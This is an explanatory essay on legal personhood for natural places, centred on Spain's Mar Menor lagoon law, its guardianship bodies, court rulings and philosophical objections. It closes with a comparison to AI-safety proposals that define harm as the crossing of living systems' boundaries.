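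Teresa Vicente, who teaches legal philosophy at the University of Murcia, led a campaign to make the Mar Menor lagoon a legal person. Spanish citizens can put a bill before parliament if they collect 500,000 signatures. Grodira and Siyez (2026) report in *El Mar Menor y sus derechos* that the campaign collected 639,826 and that only the far-right party Vox opposed the bill.

The statute, which Spain's official gazette published as *Ley 19/2022, de 30 de septiembre* (BOE, 2022), gives the lagoon the right to exist and evolve naturally, and to be protected, conserved and restored. The legal person also includes the 1,600 square kilometres of land that drain into the lagoon and the aquifers beneath that land. It therefore contains the farms that pollute the Mar Menor. This helps a guardian who wants to act against pollution at its source, but it also means that most of the legal person is land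 where people live and work.

Article 6 lets any person or organisation sue in the lagoon's name, with the lagoon as "the true interested party". Soro Mateo and Álvarez Carreño (2024), in *Derechos de la naturaleza y Constitución*, note that Spanish law otherwise guarantees such open actions only for the coast and national parks. Plaintiffs who win recover everything they spent on lawyers and experts. They are also exempt from court costs and from the deposit that courts can require before ordering a temporary halt to a project. Read literally, the exemption covers only winners, which makes little sense for the deposit because it is due before the case is decided.

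### Three bodies and an awkward voting rule

The law also created three bodies, known together as the Tutoría, or guardianship. A government decree, BOE's *Real Decreto 90/2025, de 11 de febrero* (2025), sets the rules for running them.

| Body | Members | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of Representatives | Three national officials, three regional officials and seven citizens | Proposes measures and checks that others respect the lagoon's rights |
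| Monitoring Commission, whose members are called guardians | Eight people chosen by local councils and eleven by groups such as farmers, fishers, unions and environmentalists | Reports on compliance and selects the seven citizens |
| Scientific Committee | Experts chosen by universities and research institutes | Advises the others and assesses the lagoon every year |

The presidents of the three bodies represent the lagoon together and decide by majority, following what their own bodies have agreed. Nobody receives a salary. The Tutoría can hire staff and sign contracts, but it has no guaranteed budget and depends on grants, donations and its own earnings. Campaigners filled the seven citizens' seats at first. The Monitoring Commission was to choose three replacements in 2026 and four in 2027, all local residents with a record of defending the lagoon.

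Four of the nineteen guardians represent crop or livestock farming, including two for organic and traditional farming. These four must have defended the lagoon in the past, and the campaigners who wrote the law supervised their selection. The entry requirement is stricter than the one New Zealand set for the farming representative on the Whanganui's strategy group.

The Committee of Representatives can act only if seven of its thirteen members agree, including at least four citizens and all three officials from either the national or the regional government. The seven citizens are a majority, but they cannot decide anything alone. With the support of all three officials from one government, they can overrule the other. If one official from each government withholds support, a proposal fails even if the other eleven members support it.

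The law gave the Monitoring Commission three months to form, but the government took more than two years to issue the decree. The bodies formally began work on May 29, 2025, according to Camposol Today's *Resignations shake newly formed Mar Menor oversight committee*. Vicente, the committee's first president, resigned along with its secretary before the end of the year. They said that proposals were repeatedly delayed or blocked. Both governments denied this and pointed out that the committee had approved every item on its latest agenda. That is a weak answer if the disputed proposals never reached the agenda, which outsiders cannot easily check.

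*La personificación jurídica del Mar Menor* (2025), a critical study of the law and the decree, argues more broadly that the new bodies overlap with those the region already had for the lagoon, so responsibility remains as divided as before.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Fifty-two Vox members of parliament asked Spain's Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) to strike down the law, but the court upheld it by seven votes to five in *STC 142/2024, de 20 de noviembre de 2024* (2024). Vox argued that only human beings, alone or in groups, can have rights, and that giving rights to a lagoon degrades human dignity. The majority answered that legal personality differs from human personality, and that people need healthy ecosystems to live with dignity. The constitution requires the state to protect the environment but lets parliament choose the method. The majority described Article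 6 as a kind of universal power of attorney to act for the lagoon.

Vox also objected that the rights were too vague, the argument that had defeated Toledo's law for Lake Erie. The Spanish majority replied that the law creates no new crimes or fines. Judges must look to other statutes to decide whether someone has violated the lagoon's rights and what the penalty is. This reading saved the law but limits it, because a plaintiff will usually need to show that a farmer broke some other rule.

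The five dissenting judges thought the law more symbolic than useful. They asked whether farmers who had worked legally before 2022 were now violating the lagoon's right to evolve naturally. They also noted that the law makes governments and local residents responsible for restoration without mentioning the polluters. They thought parliament could simply have made the Mar Menor a national park. A park would have given the lagoon stronger and more familiar protection, but it would not have allowed a resident to sue in the lagoon's name. Plaza Martín (2025) also criticizes the ruling in *La Hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor* and points out that parliament fast-tracked the law.

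In October 2026 the European Court of Human Rights held that the Mar Menor cannot be a victim under the European Convention, because it is neither a person nor a group of persons. El País' *El Tribunal de Estrasburgo aclara que no ha avalado* (2026) reports that the court publicly corrected the lagoon's lawyers, who had announced that it had endorsed the lagoon's legal status. That status has legal effect only in Spain, though residents can still apply to the court if their own health or homes suffer.

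### The first trial

In September 2023, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, an investigating judge in a criminal court ordered that the Mar Menor be told of its right to join a case through its Committee of Representatives. The committee did not yet exist and would not start work for another twenty months. The judge also ordered a further notice under Article 6, and at that point open standing was the only practical way for anyone to appear for the lagoon.

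The first trial with a party acting for the Mar Menor took place in early 2026. In 2015 and 2016, a farmer had piped away 70,500 cubic metres of nitrate-rich waste water from an illegal desalination plant, and the pollution had reached the lagoon. The association Amarme took part as a private prosecutor, which Spanish law allows alongside the public one. Murcia Today's *The Mar Menor makes history with its own representatives in court* reports that the farmer and the public prosecutor agreed on a guilty plea. He received a suspended sentence of about fifteen months, a fine of around €900 and a nine-month ban from farming, and agreed to pay €26,755 in compensation.

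The compensation was about 38 cents per cubic metre of polluted water. It went to the national and regional governments, although the Tutoría has the legal power to receive money for the lagoon. The public prosecutor called the penalties exemplary. Amarme's lawyer, who had wanted tougher ones, said the court had called him only an hour before the hearing.

### The lagoon in 2026

Vicente told Grodira and Siyez that the lagoon has changed a great deal and that species that had disappeared are returning. Ramón Pagán, another of the lagoon's representatives, said in the same article that its condition is still critical. Both could be right, since a few species can return to a lagoon that is still overloaded with nutrients. Neither statement can replace the Scientific Committee's yearly assessment, which should eventually show a trend.

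Most of the money for recovery comes from a national plan worth €675 million. Piñero (2026) reports in *Mar Menor* that the government has carried out about a quarter of the plan and that the independent evaluation of its results has only just begun. The government started the plan in 2022, the year the law passed, and would probably have needed one even without the law. Any improvement so far would be hard to credit to the lagoon's legal personality.

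Pagán said the national ministry keeps the representatives informed, while the regional government, run by the conservative People's Party, has never contacted them. In September 2026 that party was proposing to lower some of the penalties that a 2020 regional law sets for polluting the lagoon. Its spokesman said that everything illegal would remain illegal (Calvo and Almagro's *El PP debate rebajar las sanciones del Mar Menor* (2026)). The Committee of Representatives restated its opposition on October 1 and demanded information about water management from the authorities (El Latido's *La Tutoría del Mar Menor exige información a las administraciones* (2026)). The lagoon's rights depend on other laws for their penalties, so lower regional penalties would leave anyone suing for the lagoon with less to threaten a polluter with.

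### When two people speak for the same lagoon

Ecuador has no official spokesman for a river or forest, so when plaintiffs disagree, the judge has to listen to all of them and decide what nature's rights require. This works reasonably well when the question is whether to stop a mine, but less well when everyone claims to be protecting nature. For example, one group may want to remove a dam while another wants to keep it for the wetland that has formed behind it.

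The Mar Menor has an official spokesman, the Tutoría, but the law does not give it priority over others who sue on the lagoon's behalf. Suppose a fertiliser company offers to pay for a treatment plant. The Tutoría wants to accept, while a group of anglers, suing under Article 6, wants the factory closed. Both are acting for the same legal person. The Constitutional Court mentioned both routes without saying which prevails. A sensible judge would probably give the Tutoría's opinion more weight, because its members include scientists and people nominated by elected councils. But they also include officials whose governments may have licensed the factory, and open standing exists partly so that people can sue without relying on such officials.

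### Between lawsuits

Oversight is clearly more continuous at the Mar Menor than in Ecuador. The lagoon's Scientific Committee must assess it every year, and the other bodies must meet at least four times a year, whether or not anyone is suing. In Ecuador, a case formally remains open until the defendant has fully carried out the ruling, and the judge can order further steps. The judge can also ask officials to monitor compliance, as the court in Loja did. But this oversight covers only places that have already been the subject of a lawsuit, and the constitution assigns no one to monitor the rest.

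The Spanish bodies are fragile, though. Their members are volunteers, two of the three bodies change presidents every year, and the Committee of Representatives lost its president and secretary within months. One guardian with a small guaranteed income might be more useful to the lagoon than nineteen volunteers.

### A plaintiff who wants to lose

Open standing also lets a polluter's allies sue. A company that expects a serious lawsuit could encourage an ally to bring a weak one first. If the ally lost, Stone's rule that a loss binds the river would protect the company from suits by anyone else.

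Ecuador's statute on constitutional actions, passed in 2009, prevents the same injured party from suing the same defendant twice over the same acts. If nature counts as the injured party, a plaintiff friendly to the defendant could use up nature's only chance to sue. But judges can raise arguments that the plaintiff left out, and the statute forbids them to approve a withdrawal or settlement that is manifestly unjust or gives up rights nobody can waive. Lower courts must also send their final rulings to the Constitutional Court, which can choose one for review, as it did with Los Cedros. The Court has time to review only a small share of these rulings, so a defeat in a provincial court could easily escape notice.

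Spain's law does not require an Article 6 plaintiff to notify the Tutoría, which represents the lagoon, before suing or to ask its opinion before settling. Notice and review periods like those for American Clean Water Act suits would at least give the Tutoría time to object.

However, an objection may not be enough to stop a settlement. In the farmer's trial, the public prosecutor settled even though the association speaking for the lagoon objected. Amarme's lawyer planned to appeal, arguing that the deal was illegal without the association's consent.

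## Objections to making rivers and forests legal persons

Amarme's planned appeal assumes that a settlement can wrong a lagoon. Several philosophers think this is impossible, because a lagoon has no interests to harm. Other critics argue instead that legal personhood does little for a river, or that it harms the river, the people who live beside it or democratic government.

### Whether a river has interests

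In the 1970s the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that only beings with interests can hold rights, because rights protect interests and a representative must have interests to represent. He thought that interests come from wants and aims, which a dog has and a river lacks. A species as a whole also lacks them, though each snail darter, for example, may want food. The Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey also tied rights to interests.

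According to Varner's *Do Species Have Standing?* (1987), Stone responded to this criticism by effectively withdrawing his proposal for legal rights. He asked instead for legal "considerateness", which roughly means that the law should take natural objects into account without treating them as holders of rights.

Varner thinks Stone did not need to retreat, because species already hold "de facto" rights as the beneficiaries of the Endangered Species Act. *Callicott and Grove-Fanning*, a set of teaching notes, compares these rights to a contract that people treat as binding even if the law does not, and attributes the species' position to the Act's citizen suits.

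The Tellico Dam case partly supports Varner. The judges considered the threat to the snail darter and issued their order for its benefit, so the fish met two of Stone's three tests for holding a right. It failed the remaining test because, since *Lujan*, only a person with an injury of their own, such as a spoiled trip, can start a case for it, and this makes its right a weak one.

Varner also argues that the critics' concept of interests needs rethinking. The philosopher Paul Taylor offered a broader concept, in which every organism has a good of its own because its activities tend to keep it alive. This would cover a pine tree but not obviously a forest or a river. Opponents object that flames and hurricanes also sustain themselves but aren't thought to have interests.

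The legal philosopher Visa Kurki applies the objection to laws like New Zealand's. He argues that a parliament cannot make something a legal person merely by declaring it one. In his example, a corrupt elite passes a law declaring a Great Spaghetti Monster a legal person and collects public money as its representatives. Judges might have to apply that law, but a philosopher would not have to conclude that the monster had rights. He does not consider companies a counterexample, because a typical company is a group of people who can act together and share interests.

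Kurki argues that a legal person must be able to act and take responsibility, as an adult can, or at least be capable of being wronged, as an infant is. He thinks only sentient beings, which experience things as good or bad, and groups of such beings can be wronged. He therefore sees the Whanganui law as closer to a trust whose beneficiaries are the sentient creatures that depend on the river.

Kurki accepts that these laws are valid and that calling a river a person may be a useful fiction. If his argument is right, Te Pou Tupua could still go to court, but what it should ask for might change. For example, if a developer wanted to bury a small stream that hardly any animals used, the office could object under the Act because the stream is part of an indivisible whole, but on Kurki's view it would have much less to object to.

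Kurki's theory also has trouble with some human beings. Permanently comatose people are not sentient, yet most people believe they have rights. Kurki calls such cases exceedingly difficult and allows that these people may not hold rights. Many readers will take that as a reason to doubt the theory, including its exclusion of rivers.

### Whether personhood adds anything

Some critics, including the French legal scholar Julien Bétaille, think campaigners underrate existing environmental law. In their view, the usual problem is poor enforcement, which a new right does not fix. Since 2016 the French civil code has required whoever is responsible for ecological damage to repair it, without making rivers legal persons. Legal Planet's *Will Rights of Nature Save The World?* (2022) reports that two American scholars, Eduardo Peñalver and Laura Spitz, concluded that giving nature rights probably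 would not produce better outcomes.

South American case law gives this complaint some support. *Rethinking Nature's Rights* (Bustos, 2026), a critique in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, finds that the plaintiffs in the cases surveyed also claimed violations of their own rights, such as the rights to health and water. All of them could apparently have won on those grounds alone.

In Colombia's 2018 Amazon case, young plaintiffs sued the government over deforestation without asking for the forest to have rights. The Supreme Court recognised its rights anyway and gave the government less than a year to act. Bustos, one of the plaintiffs, now writes that it is far from clear whether those rights have reduced deforestation. Colombia's loss of primary forest fell by 49 per cent between 2022 and 2023, but a 2025 news report that Bustos cites says deforestation later rose by 43 per cent.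 The forest had the same rights throughout, so something else must explain most of the fall and later rise.

Guim and Livermore (2021), in *Where Nature's Rights Go Wrong*, argue that judges often cannot use nature's rights to decide a case. A hydroelectric dam may replace a coal plant but destroy the habitat of an endangered species, so the dam's supporters and opponents can both claim to defend nature. They used Yale's index of countries' environmental performance to test whether a single scale could measure how well nature is doing overall, and found that it could not.

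Both sides of a dispute can claim to be protecting nature's rights, as happened in the Ecuadorian town of Mera. The town had started to expand its water treatment plant without the proper permits, and the environment ministry fined it. A lower court cancelled the fine, ruling that the ministry had violated nature's rights by obstructing cleaner water. In 2015 the Constitutional Court reversed that ruling, reasoning that the ministry's decision protected nature's rights and therefore could not violate them. Mera could have made the same argument about its treatment plant. Ordinary permit law would have given a clearer answer, since the town needed permits and did not have them.

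Guim and Livermore also note that in the early Ecuadorian cases Kauffman and Martin examined, the government won whenever it invoked nature's rights, while every challenge to an important infrastructure or development project failed. The Los Cedros ruling broke that pattern in November 2021, the month Guim and Livermore's article appeared.

Some critics would prefer constitutional rights for environmental groups to legal personhood for nature, including rights to raise money, work without harassment and take part in official decisions. They draw on research comparing constitutions, in which governments seem to respect freedom of association and the right to unionise more when the constitution protects them, probably because unions have the means and the motive to defend their own rights. There is little evidence that constitutional rights to education or healthcare change what governments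 do.

This objection applies more strongly to Ecuador's Article 71, which creates no organisation, than to New Zealand's Whanganui Act, which created an office with a fund. The Atrato ruling also gave seven local organisations a recognised role. Still, a parliament could set up and fund such bodies without making the river a legal person.

Some defenders reply that declaring a river a legal person changes how people think. Local bans on smoking in public may have made smoking less acceptable, and a river's legal rights might do the same for pollution. Guim and Livermore consider this possible but speculative, and they warn that every campaign takes political attention away from others. The Yurok Tribe recognised the Klamath River in California as a legal person in 2019, but the Yurok fisherman Samuel Gensaw told Trilling that he did not feel the difference.

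### A water holder for rivers that are not persons

The Australian state of Victoria provides water for its rivers without making them legal persons. The Victorian Environmental Water Holder, a public body that started work in 2011, is itself a legal person. It holds water rights, called entitlements, under the same system as farmers and towns, and uses them to improve the health of rivers and wetlands.

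An entitlement is a right to a share of the water in a river or reservoir. During each season, officials announce how much of that share is available. Regional catchment authorities propose where extra water would do the most good, and the Water Holder chooses among the proposals and publishes a plan. Dam operators then release the water when needed. The Water Holder can also save some water for the following year, or sell it and buy water elsewhere.

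A body that holds water rights for a river might be entitled to 20 gigalitres (20 billion litres) in one reservoir but receive only half of that in a dry year. It could release 6 of its 10 gigalitres in autumn to encourage fish to spawn, use 2 to keep pools from drying out in summer, and save the last 2. A farmer with the same kind of entitlement would also receive half and could not take the river's share.

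The Water Holder's entitlements across Victoria total several hundred gigalitres a year, but it receives much less in dry years because many are low-reliability entitlements, which provide water only after the more secure ones have been met. The evidence of results is clearest for individual releases. In the Thomson River, for example, the threatened Australian grayling has spawned when autumn releases raised the water level. Such releases can work, though one good spawning season does not mean the species has recovered. Extra water also cannot undo pollution or replace trees that farmers have cleared from the banks.

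The state government appoints the Water Holder's commissioners. The water minister can set general rules for them but cannot order them to use water in a particular place. This gives them some independence, although a future parliament could change the arrangement or abolish the body.

The Whanganui River's representatives have to persuade a council to leave enough water in the river, while Victoria's commissioners can order water to be released. But Victoria's law would not have satisfied Whanganui Iwi, who wanted the state to recognise their bond with the river as well as protect its flow.

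### The river as a rival

Giving a river legal rights can weaken public support for protecting it, according to the Australian legal scholar Erin O'Donnell, who has studied bodies that hold water for rivers, such as Victoria's. The rights give the river more power, but people may feel less sympathy for a river that owns water, goes to court and appears able to look after itself than for one that seems vulnerable. Weis and Mullins, two scholars cited by Bustos, argue that rights make ecosystems compete with other legal persons for natural resources. They would rather base the law on people's duties.

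In a dry year this competition is real, because farmers cannot use the water that goes to the fish. But the conflict exists whether or not the river is a legal person. Los Angeles lost water to Mono Lake, which was never a legal person. A body that buys water entitlements from willing farmers may cause less resentment than a regulator who cuts their supply, because the farmers are at least paid.

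Officials might also decide that a river with guardians is no longer their responsibility. A well-drafted law can prevent this, as the Whanganui Act does for projects that Te Pou Tupua has approved.

Handler (2024) suggests that biocultural rights, which Colombia's judges relied on in the Atrato case, can reconcile the interests of people and nature by linking their rights. This is harder where people earn their living from activities that damage nature. In 2018 a Colombian court recognised the rights of the Páramo de Pisba, a high-altitude ecosystem in the Andes. Coal miners who worked there wanted a say in decisions about it, and the Constitutional Court later struck the ruling down. After the Amazon ruling, officials invoked the forest's rights to crack down on small farmers, who were among its poorest neighbours. Large landowners and cattle ranchers, who cause more of the deforestation,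 escaped the crackdown.

### Indigenous ideas in a Western form

Simon objected that the Whanganui law left the state in charge. The political theorist Mihnea Tănăsescu, whose work Bustos discusses at length, objects to the concept of nature's rights as well. He argues that Ecuador's constitution misrepresents the Indigenous philosophy it claims to follow by turning Pachamama into a single, universal Nature modelled on a human person. He also thinks Indigenous groups have had to describe themselves in the language of rights so that Western institutions would understand them.

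He is equally critical of the Atrato ruling. He thinks the judges relied on a stereotype of native guardianship when they identified the local guardians by ethnicity. He also objects, as others have, to making the state a guardian. Colligan groups arguments of this sort as the "self-defeating critique", the view that claims for nature's rights strengthen the power structures they are supposed to challenge.

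The Amazon ruling shows how a court can borrow Indigenous authority without consulting Indigenous people. The judgment did not mention Indigenous people, although their territories cover about 54 per cent of the Colombian Amazon, and some elders later said they had never heard of the case. Other critics object to the word "personhood". Frank Bibeau, a tribal attorney from Minnesota, told Trilling that a river is a relative and that calling it a person might be an insult. Juliette Jackson of The Klamath Tribes dislikes the word's association with corporations.

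But other Indigenous people have chosen this legal form themselves, as the Whanganui negotiators did. In 2021 a group of Kukama women in Peru sued over oil pollution in the Marañón River, which supplies their drinking water and food. A court recognised the river's rights in 2024 and named Indigenous organisations among its guardians. It also stated that the river had no legal duties, so its guardians should not have to fear the flood claims that worried officials in Uttarakhand.

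Tănăsescu himself praises the Te Urewera Act as radical because Tūhoe have a decisive role in running the forest. His objection is most convincing against laws that quote Indigenous ideas but leave Indigenous people out. It is weaker where Indigenous people negotiated the law and hold real power under it, even if the word "person" is a poor translation of their ideas.

### Judges and legislatures

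Sachs (2025), in *Anti-Democratic Rights of Nature*, argues that giving nature rights would move decisions from elected legislatures to courts. If every organism had a constitutional right to exist, a judge could strike down a popular law because it harmed a species in no danger of extinction. Constitutional courts already overturn laws that violate human rights, but Sachs thinks trillions of new rights-holders would make this power far more dangerous, because judges would usually decide what those rights required.

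Sachs is criticizing the movement's long-term ambition. He concedes that existing laws usually cover one river or area, that many go unenforced, and that the movement is far from the greatest threat to democracy. Parliaments passed the laws for the Whanganui and the Mar Menor and can amend them. Farmers in Spain also have some protection against a judge who interprets the law broadly, because the Constitutional Court ruled that the Mar Menor law creates no new offences.

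Judges may also defer to officials. In a case that Ecuador's Constitutional Court decided in 2016, an association of agricultural workers argued that the environment ministry had not protected certain public land strongly enough. The ministry replied that it alone could represent nature in decisions about protected land. The court let the association represent nature too, but then accepted the ministry's technical judgment with little scrutiny. Such deference is the opposite of what Sachs fears, but it is not much better for nature.

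His objection is stronger where judges create the rights themselves, as in Colombia and Uttarakhand. The judge who wrote the Amazon ruling later admitted that he had known little about the region's history. Bustos recommends that legislatures play a larger role, and points to the law that Colombia's Congress passed in 2024 for the Ranchería River. It specifies who sits on the river's guardian commission, including representatives of Indigenous, Afro-descendant and small farming communities, and requires two state watchdogs to monitor compliance. It also requires the authorities to provide enough money, although the Atrato's guardians were promised the same and did not receive it.

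The most far-reaching judicial statement so far is Advisory Opinion OC-32/25, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted on May 29, 2025. The court's rulings bind many Latin American countries but not the United States or Canada. In the opinion, it became the first international court to recognise nature as a holder of rights, which it described as a modern expression of the link between human rights and the environment. It said states must avoid causing significant environmental damage and must actively protect, restore and regenerate ecosystems.

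Three judges dissented from the recognition of nature's rights. The opinion interprets states' duties and does not decide a dispute about a particular river. Bustos notes that it leaves open whether nature's rights follow from the human right to a healthy environment, and whether they belong to all of nature or only to some ecosystems. National judges and legislators will have to settle these questions, so although campaigners can cite the opinion as strong authority, it contains few instructions that a court could enforce.

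It may also have changed less than its novelty suggests. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the same court had already held that the human right to a healthy environment protects forests, rivers and seas as interests in themselves, even without evidence of a risk to people. A government that followed that opinion would already have had to protect a river that nobody used. The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view in its 2026 decision on the Mar Menor.

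### Measuring the effect of personhood

None of these critics or defenders isolates the effect of personhood on a river's condition. Guim and Livermore explain why this is difficult for constitutional rights in general. Countries do not adopt such rights at random, and one that adopts a new right may already differ from its neighbours in ways that affect the result.

The same problem arises with individual rivers. Bustos observes that courts seem more willing to recognise nature's rights where the damage is severe and a vulnerable community is under threat. Simply comparing rivers with and without rights would therefore make personhood look useless or even harmful, because the rivers with rights would have been more polluted to begin with. Comparing each river with its own past would reduce this problem, but a change in rainfall or gold prices could still hide the effect of personhood.

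A fairer test would compare several similar rivers over the years before and after some of them became legal persons. It would also include rivers that received new money and a new managing body but no personhood. Otherwise, if the Whanganui became cleaner, researchers could not tell whether the cause was its legal status or the $30 million that came with it.

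## Who is entitled to speak for a river, in court or to an AI system

When the Atrato's guardians or the Mar Menor's committee make a demand, they claim to know what the river or lagoon needs and to put its interests before their own. The river or lagoon can't confirm either claim or replace its representatives if they are wrong. Political theorists have asked what could entitle anyone to speak for another in this way. Some AI researchers face a related problem when they try to define harm for machines, and one of their main proposals suits people much better than rivers.

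### What a river cannot give its representative

People usually justify speaking for others by pointing to authority, accountability or shared experience. Voters give a member of parliament authority by electing her, and she has to answer to them because they can vote her out. A tenant on a housing panel may not have been chosen by anyone, but he lives as the other tenants do and will probably notice what they would.

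O'Neill (2001) argues in *Representing people, representing nature, representing the world* that nature cannot attend a meeting, vote for its representatives or dismiss them. He was writing about small groups of citizens who discuss public policy and often claim legitimacy because their members come from different social groups. New Zealand's Te Pou Tupua is accountable to the iwi and the Crown, which can jointly remove its members, but both have their own interests in the Whanganui River.

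For O'Neill, the remaining basis for speaking for nature is knowledge of what is objectively good for it, usually combined with special care for it. *Who is entitled to speak for nature?* (Gurman and Kieser, 2025) quotes his warning that people once used such grounds to let husbands represent their wives and masters their servants. Many husbands did know their wives well and care about them, but they also gained from the arrangement. Women could eventually point out this conflict of interest in public, but a river can't, so other people have to look for it in those who speak for the river. O'Neill suspected that claims to speak for nature would always be open to dispute.

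The choice of representative matters even more under "will" theories of rights. *Does Nature Need Rights?* explains that, on these theories, to have a right is to control other people's duties, for example by waiving them, which an ecosystem cannot do. If a company wants to fix a pipe to the Whanganui's bed, the two members of Te Pou Tupua decide whether to allow it, so in practice they have the control that these theories assign to the right-holder.

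### Testing knowledge and care

Better models could narrow the experts' dispute over Mono Lake, but choosing its target level also required a value judgment. A biologist can estimate how much more waterfowl habitat a higher lake would have, but the state still had to decide whether that habitat was worth flooding the most popular place to see the tufa towers. Someone's knowledge is therefore a better reason to consult them about consequences than to let them make the decision.

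One advantage of choosing guardians for their knowledge is that outsiders can test it. A guardian who claims to understand a lake can publish a forecast of its level, and anyone can later compare the forecast with the measured level. The forecasts behind California's 1994 order for Mono Lake turned out to be wrong.

Care for a place is easy to profess. A fertiliser company can sponsor a beach clean-up, and the "meaningful relation" that Justice Douglas wanted from a valley's spokesmen could describe a logger as well as a canoeist. What people have given up for a place is better evidence that they care about it. The Atrato's community guardians, for example, work unpaid and in danger. Such sacrifice shows that people are sincere, but not that their judgement is sound.

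A natural place is safer when the people who speak for it both understand it and care about it. Los Angeles employs hydrologists who understand Mono Lake very well, but the city wants the lake's water. In Alaska, crews tried to clean oiled beaches by washing them with hot water, which harmed the clams.

Like nature, people who have not been born yet cannot choose a representative, and Gurman and Kieser compare the two. They cite the legal scholar Peter Lawrence, who argues that a spokesman for future people can rely on established human rights to life, health and subsistence. There is no similarly agreed list of what a river needs.

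### How existing laws choose

In 2023 and 2024, May and colleagues at an environmental policy clinic at SOAS in London surveyed the legal routes by which nature gets a representative. From more than 500 initiatives worldwide, they picked cases that other communities might be able to copy, read the published material on them and grouped them by legal origin.

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
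|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Can specify who the guardians are and what they may do | Takes a long time and relies on bureaucracy |
| Court rulings | Make nature's rights part of the state's administration | Judges who lack a model to follow may leave the rights vague |
| Local ordinances | Quick to pass and close to residents | Higher levels of government can override them |
| Community declarations | Communities can design them around their own place and customs | Rely on volunteers and may have little effect beyond the area |
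| Open standing | Anyone can act without an appointment | Gives nature no clear representative |

The survey leaves out each case's history and politics to make the designs easier to compare, but the history often explains why a design worked. A town that wanted to copy Te Pou Tupua would need more than the text of the Whanganui Act, because the office came out of a long-standing claim, which the Crown had reason to settle. May and colleagues also warn that most of the models are too new to judge their effects. The survey excludes private arrangements, such as guardians for nature on company boards and in student unions.

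Gurman and Kieser looked instead at how each system justifies its choice of guardian. They took 12 initiatives from an earlier comparison and examined the legal documents and previous research on each. For every case they asked who the guardians were, who chose them, and what made them competent. They found three kinds of justification:

- political authority, as when a government appoints its own officials
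- care and connection, as when an indigenous community or a campaign group takes on the role
- knowledge, as when scientists advise or sit on a committee

Most systems with appointed guardians combine these, and the Mar Menor and Atrato systems use all three. In Ecuador and Bolivia, anyone may act. Gurman and Kieser suggest that the justification is a belief in the kinship of all beings, which would give everyone enough connection to Mother Earth to defend her. Only the Indian and Bangladeshi rulings rely on political authority alone.

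They conclude that mixed systems appear more robust than those in which the government appoints only its own people. This is plausible because a change of minister is less likely to disable a guardian who also has the support of a university or a tribe. But the evidence is thin. Only two of the 12 cases relied on officials alone, and one was India's, which they describe as overturned although it is only suspended. A system can also last without succeeding. The Atrato's guardians have stayed in place for years while illegal mining has spread.

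Gurman and Kieser also warn against justifying indigenous guardians by a supposed natural harmony with the land. Doing so repeats an old colonial stereotype and can force people into a role defined by outsiders. In 2021, Innu and local authorities declared rights for Canada's Magpie River. Their declaration stresses the river's ecology and its value for kayaking, and does not explicitly mention an ancestral or spiritual bond. The stereotype can therefore fit poorly, and an Innu guardian who wants to talk about tourism is no less entitled to the post.

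### Speaking about, for and with a river

Erin O'Donnell, who worried that legal rights could make a river look like a rival, has since co-written a paper on how people might represent one. *Relational representation* (Cano Pecharroman and O'Donnell, 2024) places the options on a spectrum. At one end, people speak *about* a river, which has no voice of its own in the decision. In the middle, a guardian or trustee speaks *for* it. At the other end, people speak *with* it.

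Speaking with a river means building a relationship close enough for the river to express what the two scholars call its own agency. They consider a river a living entity that explores and shapes the land as it flows, and they think such a relationship can take generations to develop. The representative's job is to bring together different kinds of knowledge, including that of scientists and of people who have long lived beside the water. Melbourne Law School's *How do we speak for nature?* quotes O'Donnell as saying this would end "environmental paternalism", in which people decide what they believe is best for a river, and instead leave it "space to be a river".

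Suppose a river keeps breaking through the same embankment. An official speaking about the river reports the cost of repairs. A guardian speaking for it argues in court that the embankment harms the fish. Someone trying to speak with it treats the repeated breaches as information about where the river tends to flow, and brings together the engineers, farmers and families who know that stretch to ask whether the embankment should move.

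This is a sensible way to plan a flood plain, but it is less clear that it ends paternalism. The method gives the decision-maker better information but does not determine who should decide. Somebody still has to interpret the breaches, and two families who have lived on the bank for generations may interpret them differently. If the farmer whose field would flood refuses to move the embankment, an official or a judge has to decide.

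Cano Pecharroman and O'Donnell studied the Whanganui, the Atrato, the Mar Menor and Melbourne's Birrarung, or Yarra, and found all four moving towards the "speaking with" end. They chose the cases to explore the idea, so the study cannot show how common the trend is. Their model builds on Mihnea Tănăsescu, who treats representation as a claim that others can contest. The paper's introduction, which appears in Open Legal Blog Archive's *voicing rivers* (2024), quotes his fear that rights of nature have "a strong anti-democratic potential". If nature always matters more than people, whoever speaks for it can end the argument. A guardian who says "the river needs this" should therefore have to give reasons that a farmer or a biologist can challenge.

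### Harm as the crossing of a boundary

People who build AI systems need a way to tell a system what it must not damage. Writing down everything humans value is extremely hard, so some researchers have looked for a narrower rule. One candidate is that an AI system should not break through the boundaries of living things without permission.

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives a mathematical definition. He divides the world at each moment into four parts. V is the inside of a living system, such as a person's organs and thoughts. A is the part of its boundary through which it acts, and P the part through which it perceives. E is everything else. A perfect boundary would let the outside world affect the inside only through P. The amount that gets in some other way is the infiltration:

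Infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps to predict another, and t is the time. The formula measures infiltration as how much the state of the outside world would help an observer predict the system's inside and actions a moment later, if the observer already knew everything about its inside, actions and perceptions. Critch defines exfiltration in the same way for influence that leaks outwards, and then averages both over time or takes the worst moment. A shouted warning adds no infiltration because it reaches a person through the ears, but a knife does because it affects the body without going through the senses.

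The definition also requires that the boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going, as an animal does when it eats or flees. Crossing a boundary is then acceptable if it follows the system's own way of deciding. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to each other to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other.

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, has made boundaries part of a plan for keeping powerful AI systems safe. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes him as aiming to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". Rivers would not qualify under that wording unless they are sentient, and they fit the idea of boundaries badly even without the sentience requirement.

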